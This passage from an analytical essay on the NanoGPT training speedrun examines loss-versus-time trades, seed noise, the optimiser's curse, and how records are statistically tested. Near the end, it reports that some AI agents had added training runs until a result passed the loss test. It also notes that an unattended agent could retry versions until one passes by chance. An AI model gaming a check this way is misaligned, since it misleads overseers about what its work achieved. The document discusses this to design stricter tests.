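The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the ten runs. Removing 30 steps saved 1.640 seconds and added 0.00375 nats, so

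r = 0.00375 / 1.640 ≈ 0.0023 nats per second

The time saved per nat of extra loss, 1/r, is about 440 seconds, so raising the loss limit from 3.28 to 3.29 would have allowed a run about 4.4 seconds shorter. At that rate, one per cent of the run time, or 0.8 seconds, corresponds to about 0.0018 nats.

This estimate of the exchange rate is fairly rough, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.0016 to 0.0030 nats per second, because the difference in mean loss has a standard error of about 0.00055 nats. The timings add almost no uncertainty. With the attention correction in place, removing 30 of the 1,480 steps raised the loss from around 3.275 to 3.27865. This increase of just under 0.004 nats is close to the increase without the correction.

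The correction itself is small. For each token, an attention layer produces an output y by mixing "value" vectors from that token and earlier ones. The model adds y to a running representation of the token, which already contains the information in the token's own value vector v. Any part of y that points along v is therefore redundant, and the correction subtracts some of it:

y ← y − tanh(α) · (y · v̂) · v̂

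where v̂ is v scaled to length one. The model learns a separate α for each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. Every α starts at zero, so the modified model begins training identical to the old one. An earlier version subtracted the whole redundant part in three layers, and all of its runs finished just above 3.28. When the team let the model learn the strength in those layers, the heads settled on anything from 0.08 to 0.96. The record run uses the correction in six layers, which adds only 36 learned numbers.

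Compared with only removing 30 steps, adding the correction took 1.09 seconds longer and lowered the loss by 0.0045 nats. That is about 0.0042 nats per second, nearly twice the exchange rate. Extra steps would have needed about 2.0 seconds to lower the loss by the same amount, so the correction saves about 0.9 seconds at equal loss. That the correction saves time is more certain than the exchange rate itself, because even at 0.0030 nats per second, the top of the interval, extra steps would have taken 1.5 seconds.

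The team measured a saving of only 0.55 seconds over the existing code because they didn't convert all of the improvement in loss into speed. The finished record no longer trades loss for speed. It is faster than the old run and its mean loss is slightly lower, although a loss difference that small could easily be chance.

### Halving the feed-forward layers

The team's rejected attempt to halve the width of the feed-forward layers is a harder case. It saved about 13 seconds but finished about 0.04 nats over the limit. In the 30-step comparison, each step lowered the loss by 0.00375/30 = 0.000125 nats, so making up 0.04 nats would take about 320 more steps.

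These steps take about 17 seconds at the original model's 54 milliseconds per step. At the narrower model's roughly 46 milliseconds per step, they would take about 15 seconds, if it learns as much from each step as the wider model does. Both times exceed the 13 seconds saved, so the trade fails. Shortening the original run by 13 seconds would have added about 0.03 nats to the loss, less than the 0.04 added by halving the layers.

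This verdict could be wrong, however. Given the uncertainty in the slope alone, closing the 0.04-nat gap could take about 11 to 21 seconds at the narrower model's speed, and the trade would be worthwhile at the lower end of that range. The 0.04 nats also comes from a single run. Tuning the narrower model's learning rate, which the team hadn't done, might have reduced the gap.

More seriously, the calculation applies a slope measured over 30 steps to 320 steps. The loss curve flattens during training, so 320 steps would probably not be enough. If the curve follows the power law above with β = 0.28, making up the difference in loss takes about 370 steps, or 17 seconds at the narrower model's speed. This correction makes the trade look worse, but its size is only a rough estimate because β comes from different models trained on different data with AdamW. Running the narrower model for 300 to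 400 extra steps would test this directly, and ten such runs would take well under an hour.

Speedrun contestants sometimes offset the higher loss from a speedup by training for more steps. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one contributor removed the first feed-forward layer because a test had shown that it mattered least, then added steps to make up for part of the increase in loss.

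### Damage that more training cannot repair

Everything so far assumes that more training can undo the added loss. Researchers have examined this assumption closely for low-precision arithmetic. Recent GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers up to about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but the coarser rounding raises the loss.

*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss as something a developer can reverse by training on more tokens. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. The paper models coarser rounding in the backward pass as equivalent to training on only a fraction e of the tokens, so reaching the same loss takes 1/e times as many. The backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the computation, so if 4-bit arithmetic doubles its speed and the forward pass stays at 8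 bits, training becomes 1.5 times as fast overall. The trade is then worthwhile whenever e is above two thirds, however long the run, because the time saved and the time spent on extra tokens both grow in proportion to its length.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of the damage is permanent. They illustrate this with a single weight whose best value is 1/4, in a model that must round the weight to a whole number before using it. The best whole number is 0, but the slope of the loss there pushes the stored weight up until it rounds to 1. The slope at 1 then pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average loss stays 1/8 above the loss at 0 however long training continues.

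Permanent damage changes the test. Let ε be the permanent loss and u the part of the old run's loss that more data could still remove, which is k · D^(−β) in the formula above. To get back to its old loss, the run needs its number of tokens multiplied by

(1 − ε/u)^(−1/β)

Suppose ε is 0.02 nats and β is 0.28. If u is 0.5 nats, the run needs about 16 per cent more tokens to make up for the higher loss. In a run about 26 times as long, u would fall to 0.2 nats and the run would need about 46 per cent more. A number format that processes tokens 1.3 times as fast would therefore be a good trade for the shorter run but not for the longer one. Once u has fallen to ε, no amount of extra training can make up for the higher loss.

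Kim and colleagues used their fitted law to predict the best mix of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic for different computing budgets. If 4-bit training is three times as fast as 16-bit training, and 8-bit training 1.8 times as fast, 8 bits become the better choice at around 10²⁰ operations for the forward pass, but only at around 5 × 10²² for the backward pass. Part of the reason is that rounding does less harm in the backward pass. In a 430-million-parameter model, rounding only the backward pass to 4 bits raised the loss from 3.245 to 3.255 with the best method, while rounding both passes raised it to at least 3.280.

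The evidence for permanent damage is much better for the forward pass than for the backward pass. Removing the permanent forward term from the law tripled its error on runs that Kim and colleagues had left out of the fit, but removing the backward term increased the error by only about 9 per cent. Their largest runs used at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the crossover for the backward pass is an extrapolation by a factor of about 250.

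Measuring the extra training needed to close a loss gap is safer than extrapolating it. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports this measurement for two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. After a trillion tokens, the model trained with MXFP4 had the higher loss, and it needed 1.36 trillion tokens in total to match the model trained with NVFP4. Training with MXFP4 would therefore have to process tokens at least 1.36 times as fast to be worth choosing for that run.

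*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports a speed ratio very close to this one for a model with 8 billion parameters. Hu's MXFP4 code processed 37,200 tokens per second on each GPU, 1.35 times as many as the 27,600 for NVFP4 in Nvidia's software library. The two sources used different run lengths, and some of Hu's speed came from better programming rather than from the format, so together they show only that the choice could be close. Hu's ordinary 16-bit run processed 18,800 tokens per second. The MXFP4 run was almost twice as fast and ended with a training loss 2.11 per cent higher. Whether that was a good trade also depends on how much the loss could have fallen if the saved time had been spent on more training.

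### Compromise or Goodhart failure?

People who accept this test can still disagree about what to call the trades. One view is that they are ordinary engineering compromises, because developers care about time as well as loss. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis of the speedrun's records, says that people ultimately care about wall-clock time, energy and cost. Castro and colleagues likewise criticise earlier work for insisting that lower precision cause no loss of accuracy. Under that requirement, a developer must use the fastest format that preserves accuracy, even when a faster one would give a better model on the same budget.

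Developers already make similar trades, and nobody considers them failures of measurement. For example, they can finish a run sooner by spreading larger batches over more GPUs, but beyond a certain batch size the run needs noticeably more tokens to reach the same loss. Bergsma and colleagues define a critical batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. In their model, doubling that batch size cuts the number of steps by a quarter and increases the total computation by half. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how urgently the developer needs the model.

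The speedrun's official purpose, which Jordan states as "gotta go fast", also supports this view. Taken literally, it means that nothing is lost when a run ends at 3.2799 rather than lower.

The opposing view is that these trades are Goodhart failures, because the loss limit is only a proxy for a good model. The limit comes from a reproduction of GPT-2, which people wanted for its general abilities with text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also states that the speedrun "suffers from benchmark hacking" and that some of its improvements may work only at one model size. Jordan calls the objection that the contest merely overfits to validation loss "hard to refute", and expects some of the methods to fail in larger models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes gives a general reason to worry, since a thorough search will sacrifice whatever its score leaves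 out.

There is also some evidence that a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. When Hu tested the 8-billion-parameter models on downstream tasks, the recipes ranked differently than they did on training loss. This doesn't show that the faster recipes are systematically worse than expected from their losses, because task scores are noisy and some fast recipes may be better than expected.

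The ordinary-compromise view is right that a higher loss is not in itself a sign of failure. Everyone who ends a training run has decided that a lower loss isn't worth more time. This justifies a shorter run, but if the estimate above is correct, it doesn't justify halving the feed-forward layers, because a shorter run of the original code would have given a better model in the same time. A developer who wants both speed and a low loss therefore has no reason to choose the narrower model, but an automated search that scores only time would keep it.

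The Goodhart view is right that the exchange rate covers only the loss that someone has measured. But a change isn't a Goodhart failure just because validation loss is an imperfect measure, or Muon would be one too. Calling a particular change a Goodhart failure requires evidence that it made the model worse in some way its validation loss doesn't show. Meeting the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues isn't enough, because even a long and a short run of the same code satisfy it.

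The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is more helpful, because it depends on whether optimising the proxy left the designer worse off than before. For training, it needs one adjustment, which is to compare the new code with the old code run for whatever length of time suits the developer. A developer in a great hurry might prefer the narrower model after 67 seconds to the original after 80, and so be better off than before. But the same developer would be better off still with a 67-second run of the original code.

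A developer can test such a trade by training the changed code until it reaches the old code's loss and comparing the times, then comparing the two models on other things that matter, such as performance on different kinds of text or on useful tasks. If the new code reaches that loss sooner and its model is as good, the change is sound engineering, even if it raised the loss at the original number of steps. If the new code takes longer, a search that keeps it for its time score is a case of Goodhart's law, with time as the failed proxy. If it is faster but its model is worse, validation loss is the failed proxy. The attention correction passes the time comparison, and the halved layers probably fail it. The October 2026 lookup-table record passes easily, so whether it is a Goodhart failure depends on how its model performs on the other measures.

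## What happens to loss when it only has to stay under a limit?

In a speedrun, any faster run within the loss limit counts, so contestants don't have to check whether a shorter run of the old code would have been a better way to save time. Lowering the loss gains them nothing until they use the improvement to shorten the run.

The losses of recent records fit this incentive. In October 2025, the contestant ClassicLarry (2025) submitted a record of 140.7 seconds with a mean loss of 3.2780. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, with a mean loss of 3.2787 in ten test runs. The time had fallen by 42 per cent, while the loss had changed by less than 0.001 nats. Records finish slightly below 3.28 because the contest's statistical test requires a small margin. One record from February 2026 passed with a p-value of 0.0097, just under the permitted 0.01.

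### Turning a loss margin into time

Contestants turn lower loss into shorter training time by finding a change that lowers the loss at the same number of steps, then removing steps until the loss is back near the limit. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), the May 2026 team's account of its record, calls removing these steps "spending the headroom". For example, the team removed 30 steps after adding its attention correction.

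An earlier example is a technique called backout. The model makes its prediction from the running representation of the token that its layers have built up. Some of what the early layers add helps the later layers but is of little use for the prediction itself. Backout lets the model subtract part of it just before predicting:

x ← x − λ · x₈

where x is the final representation, x₈ is the representation after the eighth layer, and λ is a learned number that settles near one half.

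Backout first appeared on the track for the larger model, in a record run that took 5,550 steps instead of 5,590. That run alone couldn't show how much backout had lowered the loss, because training for fewer steps had offset some of the improvement. *modded nanogpt backout* (2025) describes later experiments on why the technique works, which restored the 40 steps so that the new and old models had the same amount of training.

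ClassicLarry then brought backout to the main track and cut the run from 2,380 steps to 2,290. The time fell from 146.9 seconds to 140.7. At about 61 milliseconds per step, cutting 90 steps saved roughly 5.5 seconds. Shrinking an array of scaling factors from 72 entries to 64, which happened to suit the hardware better, saved another 1.8 seconds. Together these savings come to about 7.3 seconds, but the run was only 6.2 seconds faster, so the remaining changes probably made each step slightly slower.

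Backout may not account for all of the 90 steps cut. ClassicLarry describes the cut as "pulling down number of steps following last PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the shared code), which suggests that the previous record's loss was lower than the limit required. The time a record saves is therefore an unreliable measure of the idea behind it, since some of the saving can come from someone else's earlier improvement.

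Using up a margin can also rule out a better trade, even though the margin looks free to use. At the exchange rate from May 2026, a margin of 0.004 nats is worth about 1.75 seconds. Suppose a search first tries a smaller layer, which saves 1 second and uses up all 0.004 nats. A rule that accepts any faster run under the limit will accept this change. If the search then tries removing 32 steps, which would have saved 1.75 seconds, the loss goes over the limit and the rule rejects the change. The search ends up with the worse trade because it tried that one first, and the final loss doesn't show that a better one was available.

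### Records that gave up loss for speed

Contestants have accepted higher loss in exchange for smaller models and lower-precision arithmetic, as well as shorter runs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by ClassicLarry, includes several changes of this kind from September 2025. It gives no figures for the effect of each change on loss.

The clearest example of trading loss for speed is the removal of the first feed-forward layer. The official record fell by only about 0.8 seconds, from 2.731 to 2.717 minutes, not the 1.5 seconds estimated in the post. The contributor also added extra steps to "partially compensate", which may explain the difference. "Partially" implies that the loss still ended up higher than before. The record still had to stay within the 3.28 limit, so the previous code must have had some margin, or another change must have supplied it.

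An AI system from Hiverge saved about half a second by keeping more of the arithmetic in bfloat16, with what the post calls a "minimal increase in loss". It used this coarser format for the loss calculation and the output layer, among other places, but left the attention and feed-forward weights in 32-bit format because rounding them raises the loss more. Someone had evidently compared the effects of rounding different parts of the model, but "minimal" could mean 0.0001 nats or 0.001, and in a run this short an increase of 0.001 would cancel much or all of the time saved.

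It is less certain that the third change made the loss worse. The input embeddings and the output layer hold weights for about 50,000 tokens, and the eight GPUs have to exchange updates for all of them. Updating these weights only every other step halves that traffic and, by the post's estimate, saved 4 seconds. The post argues that less frequent updates need not slow learning, because different parts of a model have different ideal batch sizes and these weights now learn from two batches at a time. ClassicLarry removed 90 steps in the next record, so the change probably hadn't raised the loss much.

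Older records contain similar cuts, but usually combined with other changes. In Jordan's list, a record from December 2024 dropped an attention layer and also improved the way the model encodes token positions. One from January 2025 moved the output layer to 8-bit arithmetic and changed the learning-rate schedule. Each saved around 15 seconds in total, but the list doesn't show how much of that came from accepting a higher loss. On the track for the larger model, a record from April 2025 took the 8-bit output layer out again, so at least that trade was apparently no longer worthwhile there.

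*New Record* (chrisjmccormick, 2026), a contestant's pull request from February 2026, gives much better measurements. It reports times and losses for a series of small changes, each building on the one before.

| Version | Runs | Time (s) | Mean validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 8 | 89.61 | 3.2773 |
| Code reorganised | 4 | 89.75 | 3.2779 |
| Token embeddings added back in before attention, not after it | 8 | 89.44 | 3.2785 |
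| Scaling factors after attention removed from some layers | 8 | 89.26 | 3.2792 |
| Two program classes removed | 8 | 88.87 | 3.2790 |

Over the whole series, the code became 0.73 seconds faster and the loss rose by 0.0017 nats. At the exchange rate from May 2026, removing that much loss would take about 0.74 seconds of extra training, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The individual changes differ, though. Removing the two program classes saved 0.39 seconds, more than half of the total, without raising the loss. Moving the embeddings saved 0.31 seconds and added 0.0006 nats, which would take about 0.26 seconds to recover. Removing the scaling factors saved 0.18 seconds and added 0.0007 nats, which would take about 0.30 seconds to recover. On these figures, moving the embeddings was a slightly favourable trade and removing the scaling factors was a bad one.

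chrisjmccormick nevertheless reversed the first "in order to get under 3.28" and kept the second. This isn't clearly a mistake. The differences in loss are small compared with the variation between runs, and the exchange rate comes from a later version of the code. When the contestant later tried putting scaling factors back to lower the loss, it went up. They also found that some changes had different effects once the surrounding code had changed, so a loss measured for one version may not carry over to the next.

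The limit did stop some trades in this case. The contestant abandoned moving the embeddings, and also abandoned merging another set of scaling factors into the feed-forward weights. The second change was slightly faster but raised the loss. The finished version used the same 1,490 steps as its baseline and was 0.97 seconds faster, with a mean loss of 3.2788 compared with the baseline's 3.2782.

From this experience, chrisjmccormick concludes that "System improvements rarely seem to justify adding back steps." In other words, when a faster implementation raises the loss, the extra steps needed to lower it again usually take more time than the implementation saves.

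### Fixed and moving reference points

The speedrun's limit has stayed at 3.28 since the contest began. A developer without a fixed limit might instead compare each change with the last accepted version, as code reviewers usually do, and allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance. Each accepted version then becomes the reference for the next change, so with a tolerance of τ nats, n accepted changes can raise the loss by as much as n × τ.

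Suppose an 80-second run has a loss of 3.275, the exchange rate is 0.0023 nats per second, and the tolerance is 0.003 nats. A search finds twenty changes with additive effects, each of which saves 0.5 seconds and adds 0.002 nats to the loss.

With the moving reference, the search accepts all twenty. The run is now 10 seconds shorter, but its loss has risen by 0.04 nats to 3.315. Getting back to 3.275 takes about 0.04/0.0023 ≈ 17 seconds of extra training. The run then takes 87 seconds, so twenty successive speedups have made it 7 seconds slower at equal loss. (If the changes made each step faster, the extra steps would take closer to 15 seconds. The flattening of the loss curve would push the figure up again.)

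With a fixed limit of 3.28, the search accepts the first two changes, which together save 1 second and raise the loss by 0.004 nats to 3.279, and rejects the third. Removing steps would have saved about 1.7 seconds for the same increase in loss, so the two changes were still bad trades, but the developer lost less than a second by accepting them.

The harm here comes from the individual changes rather than their number. Each one saves 0.5 seconds but would take about 0.87 seconds to repair. If they added 0.0005 nats each, all twenty together would add 0.01 nats, which would take a little over 4 seconds to recover, and the developer would come out almost 6 seconds ahead. A search with a moving reference would accept both sets of changes, and in both cases it would leave the loss at its new, higher level unless someone lengthened the run again.

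Loss has drifted slightly in the contest itself. In May 2025 Jordan re-timed the existing record with a newer version of PyTorch and also changed some constants in the output layer's 8-bit arithmetic, expecting a slight improvement. The next four records changed only how the computer carried out the training. The rules exempted such entries from statistical tests of their loss, because these changes should not affect it. The holder of one of the four records ran the tests anyway and found that at least two of them, and probably all four, had a mean loss of 3.281.

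Jordan let the records stand and thinks the altered constants were the most likely cause. A new record in July brought the loss back under the limit. The excess was only 0.001 nats, but in a three-minute run it might be worth about a second, if the loss curve had roughly the same shape as in May 2026. Two of the four records improved the time by less than that. Their speedups were still real, since the code they started from probably had the same excess. The error was assuming that the starting code met the limit, which nobody had to check as long as submitters claimed only that their changes left the loss unchanged.

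That claim is also less certain than it sounds. chrisjmccormick reports that mathematically equivalent changes often alter the loss, apparently because the computer performs the operations in a different order and rounds differently. One of three such rewrites made the loss consistently worse, and the contestant left it out. They add that these unexpected effects have helped about as often as they have hurt.

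Random changes in loss accumulate much more slowly than deliberate trades of loss for speed. If twenty changes each move the loss by 0.002 nats in a random direction, the typical total is √20 × 0.002 ≈ 0.009 nats, compared with 0.04 nats when every change raises it. So a moving reference may do little harm in a search confined to equivalent rewrites. It becomes dangerous when the search can also shrink the model or shorten the run, because those changes usually raise the loss.

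Unlike a fixed limit, a moving reference can prevent a single change from giving back much of an earlier improvement. Suppose a new training optimiser lowers the loss from 3.279 to 3.260. Under the speedrun's rules, contestants can convert the whole improvement into speed, and they have every reason to do so. A developer who compares each change with the last accepted version would reject a single change that raised the loss by 0.01 nats, though a long series of smaller increases could still use up the improvement. Neither rule is enough for a developer who wants to keep some of each improvement and also bound the total damage.

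### What the limit protects

Jordan defines the speedrun's goal as assigning a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text, which means the model's total loss on those tokens can be at most about 34.4 million nats. A fixed limit keeps the total from rising above this level however many changes the search makes, even if each one looked harmless and nobody knows which one raised the loss.

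The overall loss can stay the same while the losses on individual tokens change. In a made-up example, a faster model's loss is 0.09 nats higher on the tenth of tokens that come from technical text and 0.01 nats lower on the rest. These differences cancel, so the model passes. But its typical probability for the right token in technical text has fallen by about 9 per cent, which would matter to someone who wanted to use it for such text. Contestants have no incentive to look for shifts like this, and the rules don't require them to report loss by kind of text. The October 2026 record has very low losses on passages from its lookup table, so its losses are distributed quite differently from those of a model without one.

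The limit also does not restrict how much computation the finished model needs. The rules allow contestants to choose any sequence length for validation, provided the result is still a valid probability model. Several records from September 2025 use this freedom by extending the attention windows of some layers after training. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one version in which the longest window grows from 1,408 tokens to 2,560 after the last training step. The model can use the extra context without having trained at that length.

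This is a real improvement in prediction, and it leaves more room under the loss limit without adding training steps. One of the September records came from lengthening the validation windows and dropping the first attention layer, which together saved 1.2 seconds. The longer windows may well have made up for the missing layer, although Jordan's list doesn't separate their effects. Looking further back generally takes more computation for each prediction, while dropping a layer takes less. That balance doesn't matter in a contest about training time, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who trains a model once and then runs it for millions of users.

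## How does random variation make a bad trade look like a gain?

In the February 2026 pull request, removing some scaling factors saved 0.18 seconds and appeared to add 0.0007 nats to the final loss, which would make it a bad trade. But a difference that small could easily be chance, because two training runs of the same code end with slightly different losses. Each run starts from random initial weights, which depend on a number called the seed. The seed may also set the order of the training text. Seed noise is the variation in final loss between runs that differ only in their seeds.

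### How large seed noise is

The baseline for the May 2026 record had a reported seed noise of about 0.0014 nats per run, measured as a standard deviation. At the exchange rate of 0.0023 nats per second, that is equivalent to about 0.6 seconds of training. Random variation in a single run's loss is therefore nearly as large as the 0.0018 nats that would cancel a 1 per cent (0.8-second) time saving.

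Suppose a change saves 0.8 seconds but really adds 0.0028 nats of loss, which is 0.001 nats more than the time saved is worth. A developer trains the old and new code once each and compares the losses. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.0020 nats, so this bad trade looks good about 31 per cent of the time. With eight runs of each version, the standard deviation falls to 0.0007 nats and the developer is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Noise can also hide a good trade. A change that saves 0.8 seconds and adds only 0.0008 nats has the same 31 per cent chance of looking bad after one run of each version.

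Greater precision takes many more runs because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. To detect a difference of 0.001 nats four times out of five, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a developer needs about 24 runs of each version, or an hour of training. Detecting 0.0005 nats takes nearly 100 runs of each. The February contestant ran each version eight times, so if the noise was the same, the standard error was about as large as the 0.0007 nats attributed to the scaling factors. The true effect could then plausibly be anything from a reduction of 0.0007 nats to an increase of 0.0021.

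Other training setups can be much noisier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, about six times the speedrun's. Retraining very large models repeatedly to measure the noise would take too much compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating it from the scatter of scores over the last checkpoints of a single run.

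The speedrun's times vary much less from run to run than its losses. In the May 2026 tests, the standard deviation of the time was between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds per run. A developer can therefore measure a saving of half a second quite well with a run or two, but needs many more runs to measure how much the change raised the loss.

Timing noise can matter more in other contests. vineeth98 runs a speedrun for LoRA fine-tuning, a way of adapting a trained model that takes relatively little compute, and ranks entries by their mean time over three runs. Clean runs vary by about 2 to 5 per cent. One commenter calculated that at 525 seconds, two entries less than about 20 seconds apart should count as a tie. That band is rather narrow, because it is only one standard error of the difference if the noise is 5 per cent. Two equally fast entries would differ by more than that about a third of the time.

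### The best of many noisy results

The errors above come from testing one change. A search that tests many changes and keeps the best also tends to overrate the winner. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calls this regressional effect the optimiser's curse and shows that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased. In its example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one, yet the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

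With 20 options, the expected maximum rises to about 1.87 standard deviations. Suppose someone tests 20 variants of the speedrun code, none of which changes the loss or the time. The best one will appear to lower the loss by the following amounts.

| Runs of each variant | Standard error of its mean loss (nats) | Apparent gain of the best of 20 (nats) | Worth in training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
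| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0026 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |

The May 2026 record was about 0.6 seconds faster than its baseline. So a search that ran each variant once could show a gain twice that size from changes that do nothing. With eight runs per variant, chance alone would still produce a gain about two thirds the size of the record's.

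The same luck can make bad trades look good. Suppose the 20 variants are instead bad trades like those in the moving-reference example, each saving 0.5 seconds but actually adding 0.002 nats. With one run each, about five will look like good trades, even if the developer knows the old code's loss exactly. The best will appear to lower the loss by about 0.0006 nats as well as save half a second. With eight runs each, the best will look roughly break-even.

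*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. If 20 changes all take the same time and the developer has to choose one, the one with the lowest measured loss is still the best bet. The estimate matters when the developer compares it with something else, such as the seconds saved or the option of leaving the code alone. In the example above, making any of the changes is a mistake.

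Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the developer would have expected before testing, much as the regressional formula does. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some simulated figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move further apart. The curse will therefore be weaker in a search on inefficient code, where some changes save many seconds, than in one on code that contestants have already refined for two years.

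### Keeping whatever scores better

Most automated searches repeat this selection many times. Suppose a search proposes 100 changes, and each is worse than the current code by 0.001 nats after allowing for any time it saves. For each change, the search trains once with the current code and once with the changed code, and keeps the change if it scores better. About 31 of the 100 will pass. Together they make the code worse by about 0.031 nats, which would take around 13 seconds of training to repair. But the logged improvements add up to about 0.039 nats, because each accepted change scored better in its own test. If the search ran each version eight times, about 8 changes would pass, and they would make the code worse by about 0.008 nats.

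Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in real loops, though not in model training. Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, the loop scored them on a small set of questions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

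When the loops used 16 questions for selection, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, classifying messages from bank customers, the average reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but real accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a difference well within the noise.

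The noise in these loops comes from having few questions, and the noise in the speedrun comes from having few runs, but selection works on both in the same way. If a search keeps the current code's lucky score and doesn't train that code again, as these loops do, each new change has to beat a score that is too high. This could protect the search from overstating later gains, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. Their loops overstated later gains less than they would have with fresh measurements, which fits the idea without proving it. Lock-in could also make a search reject real improvements.

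More careful acceptance rules didn't help the loops as much as one might expect. One rule chose the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs with 16 questions, this rule ended 1.6 points below keeping the best scorer, with a standard error of 1.2. Enlarging the question set always made the reported gains more accurate, but it improved the real gains on only some tasks.

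### The speedrun's test

The speedrun doesn't rely on the contestants' own comparisons. The p-value that Jordan's rules require to be below 0.01 is the probability of getting results at least this good if the code's true mean loss were exactly 3.28. Contestants can calculate it with a one-sample t-test:

t = (3.28 − m) / (s / √n)

where m is the mean loss of the n submitted runs and s is their standard deviation. A larger t means a smaller p-value.

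The test requires a smaller loss margin when a contestant submits more runs. With seed noise of 0.0014 nats, eight runs need to average about 0.0015 nats below the limit, while 40 runs need only about 0.0005. The difference corresponds to about 0.4 seconds of training, so a contestant can gain time on a rival by submitting more runs of the same code.

A threshold of 0.01 limits false passes to 1 per cent for a single test. A search that keeps trying gets many chances. If 100 independent attempts all have a true mean exactly at the limit, the probability that at least one passes is

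1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At eight runs per attempt, this would take about 18 hours on one machine, so an unattended agent could easily do it. Adding runs to a failed attempt until it passes has a similar effect, because each check of the results is another chance to pass by luck.

The damage would be small, however. If the true mean is 0.0005 nats above the limit and each attempt has eight runs, the chance of passing falls to about 0.04 per cent per attempt, or 4 per cent over 100 attempts, treating the seed noise as known. Repeated attempts could therefore get code that is slightly over the limit past the test, at a gain of perhaps 0.2 seconds, but hardly anything worse. To prevent this, the organisers could divide the p-value threshold by the number of attempts. For 100 attempts, the required p-value would be 0.0001, and the larger margin would add about 0.3 seconds to each entrant's time. But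 the organisers would need to know the number of attempts, and contestants don't have to report failures.

The test is much less informative about whether a particular change was a good idea, because it doesn't compare the new code with the old. *Record submissions*, a guide to OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, describes a rule that makes this comparison. Entrants have ten minutes to train on eight H100s, and a new record must beat the current one by at least 0.005 nats, also at p < 0.01. This makes a lucky record unlikely, but it also excludes small real gains. At the speedrun's exchange rate, 0.005 nats corresponds to about 2.2 seconds, four times what the May 2026 record saved.

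### Checking the May 2026 record

The May 2026 team reports a p-value of about 0.0014 from what it describes as a Welch test, which compares the means of two groups of runs. Here the groups would be runs of the record code and runs of the baseline, whose mean losses differed by 0.00076 nats. But with ten runs of each and the reported standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 0.00057 nats, so a Welch test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.10.

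The reported figure matches the one-sample test against 3.28. The record's ten runs averaged 0.00135 nats below the limit with a standard error of 0.00033, so t is about 4.07 and p is 0.0014. The team presumably ran the test that the rules require but mislabeled it.

The baseline does worse on the same test. Its ten runs averaged 3.27941, only 0.00059 nats below the limit (p ≈ 0.115), so the existing record code would not have qualified on these runs. The earlier record may still be valid, because the team ran the code on H200s, while the official machines use H100s, and ten runs are often too few to confirm such a thin margin. If a record's true mean is only just far enough below the limit to pass, a repeat of the test will fail about half the time. Records are also selected for having passed a test, so their true losses are probably a little higher on average than the losses in their submitted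 runs.

The mislabelled test doesn't weaken the case for the attention correction, because the better evidence is a comparison with the old code at the same number of steps. With 30 steps removed from both, the correction lowered the mean loss by 0.0045 nats, about ten times the standard error of the difference. The number of ideas the team tried can't explain a drop that large, since the best of 24 worthless ideas, with eight runs each, would appear to lower the loss by about 0.001 nats. The team also repeated the comparison on a rented machine with eight H100s. Over eleven new runs, the code with the correction averaged a loss of 3.27890 (p ≈ 0.006) and was 0.69 seconds faster than the baseline.

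### A stricter bar for AI agents

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes a stricter version of the test for agents trying to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps. To claim a record, an agent must submit its code to a script that runs the training exactly eight times, on fixed seeds the agent can't change. The mean loss must be below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 nats under the limit. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at about one in a thousand. That figure implies seed noise of about 0.0013 nats. If the noise were 0.0014 nats, the chance would be about two in a thousand.

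Fixing the number of runs prevents an agent from adding more until the result passes, which some agents had done in earlier experiments. Fixing the seeds prevents it from resubmitting the same code to get luckier ones. But the agent can still submit many different versions of the code, and each could pass by luck. If that chance is one in a thousand for a version exactly at the limit, 100 such independent versions would have about a 10 per cent chance of producing a false record.

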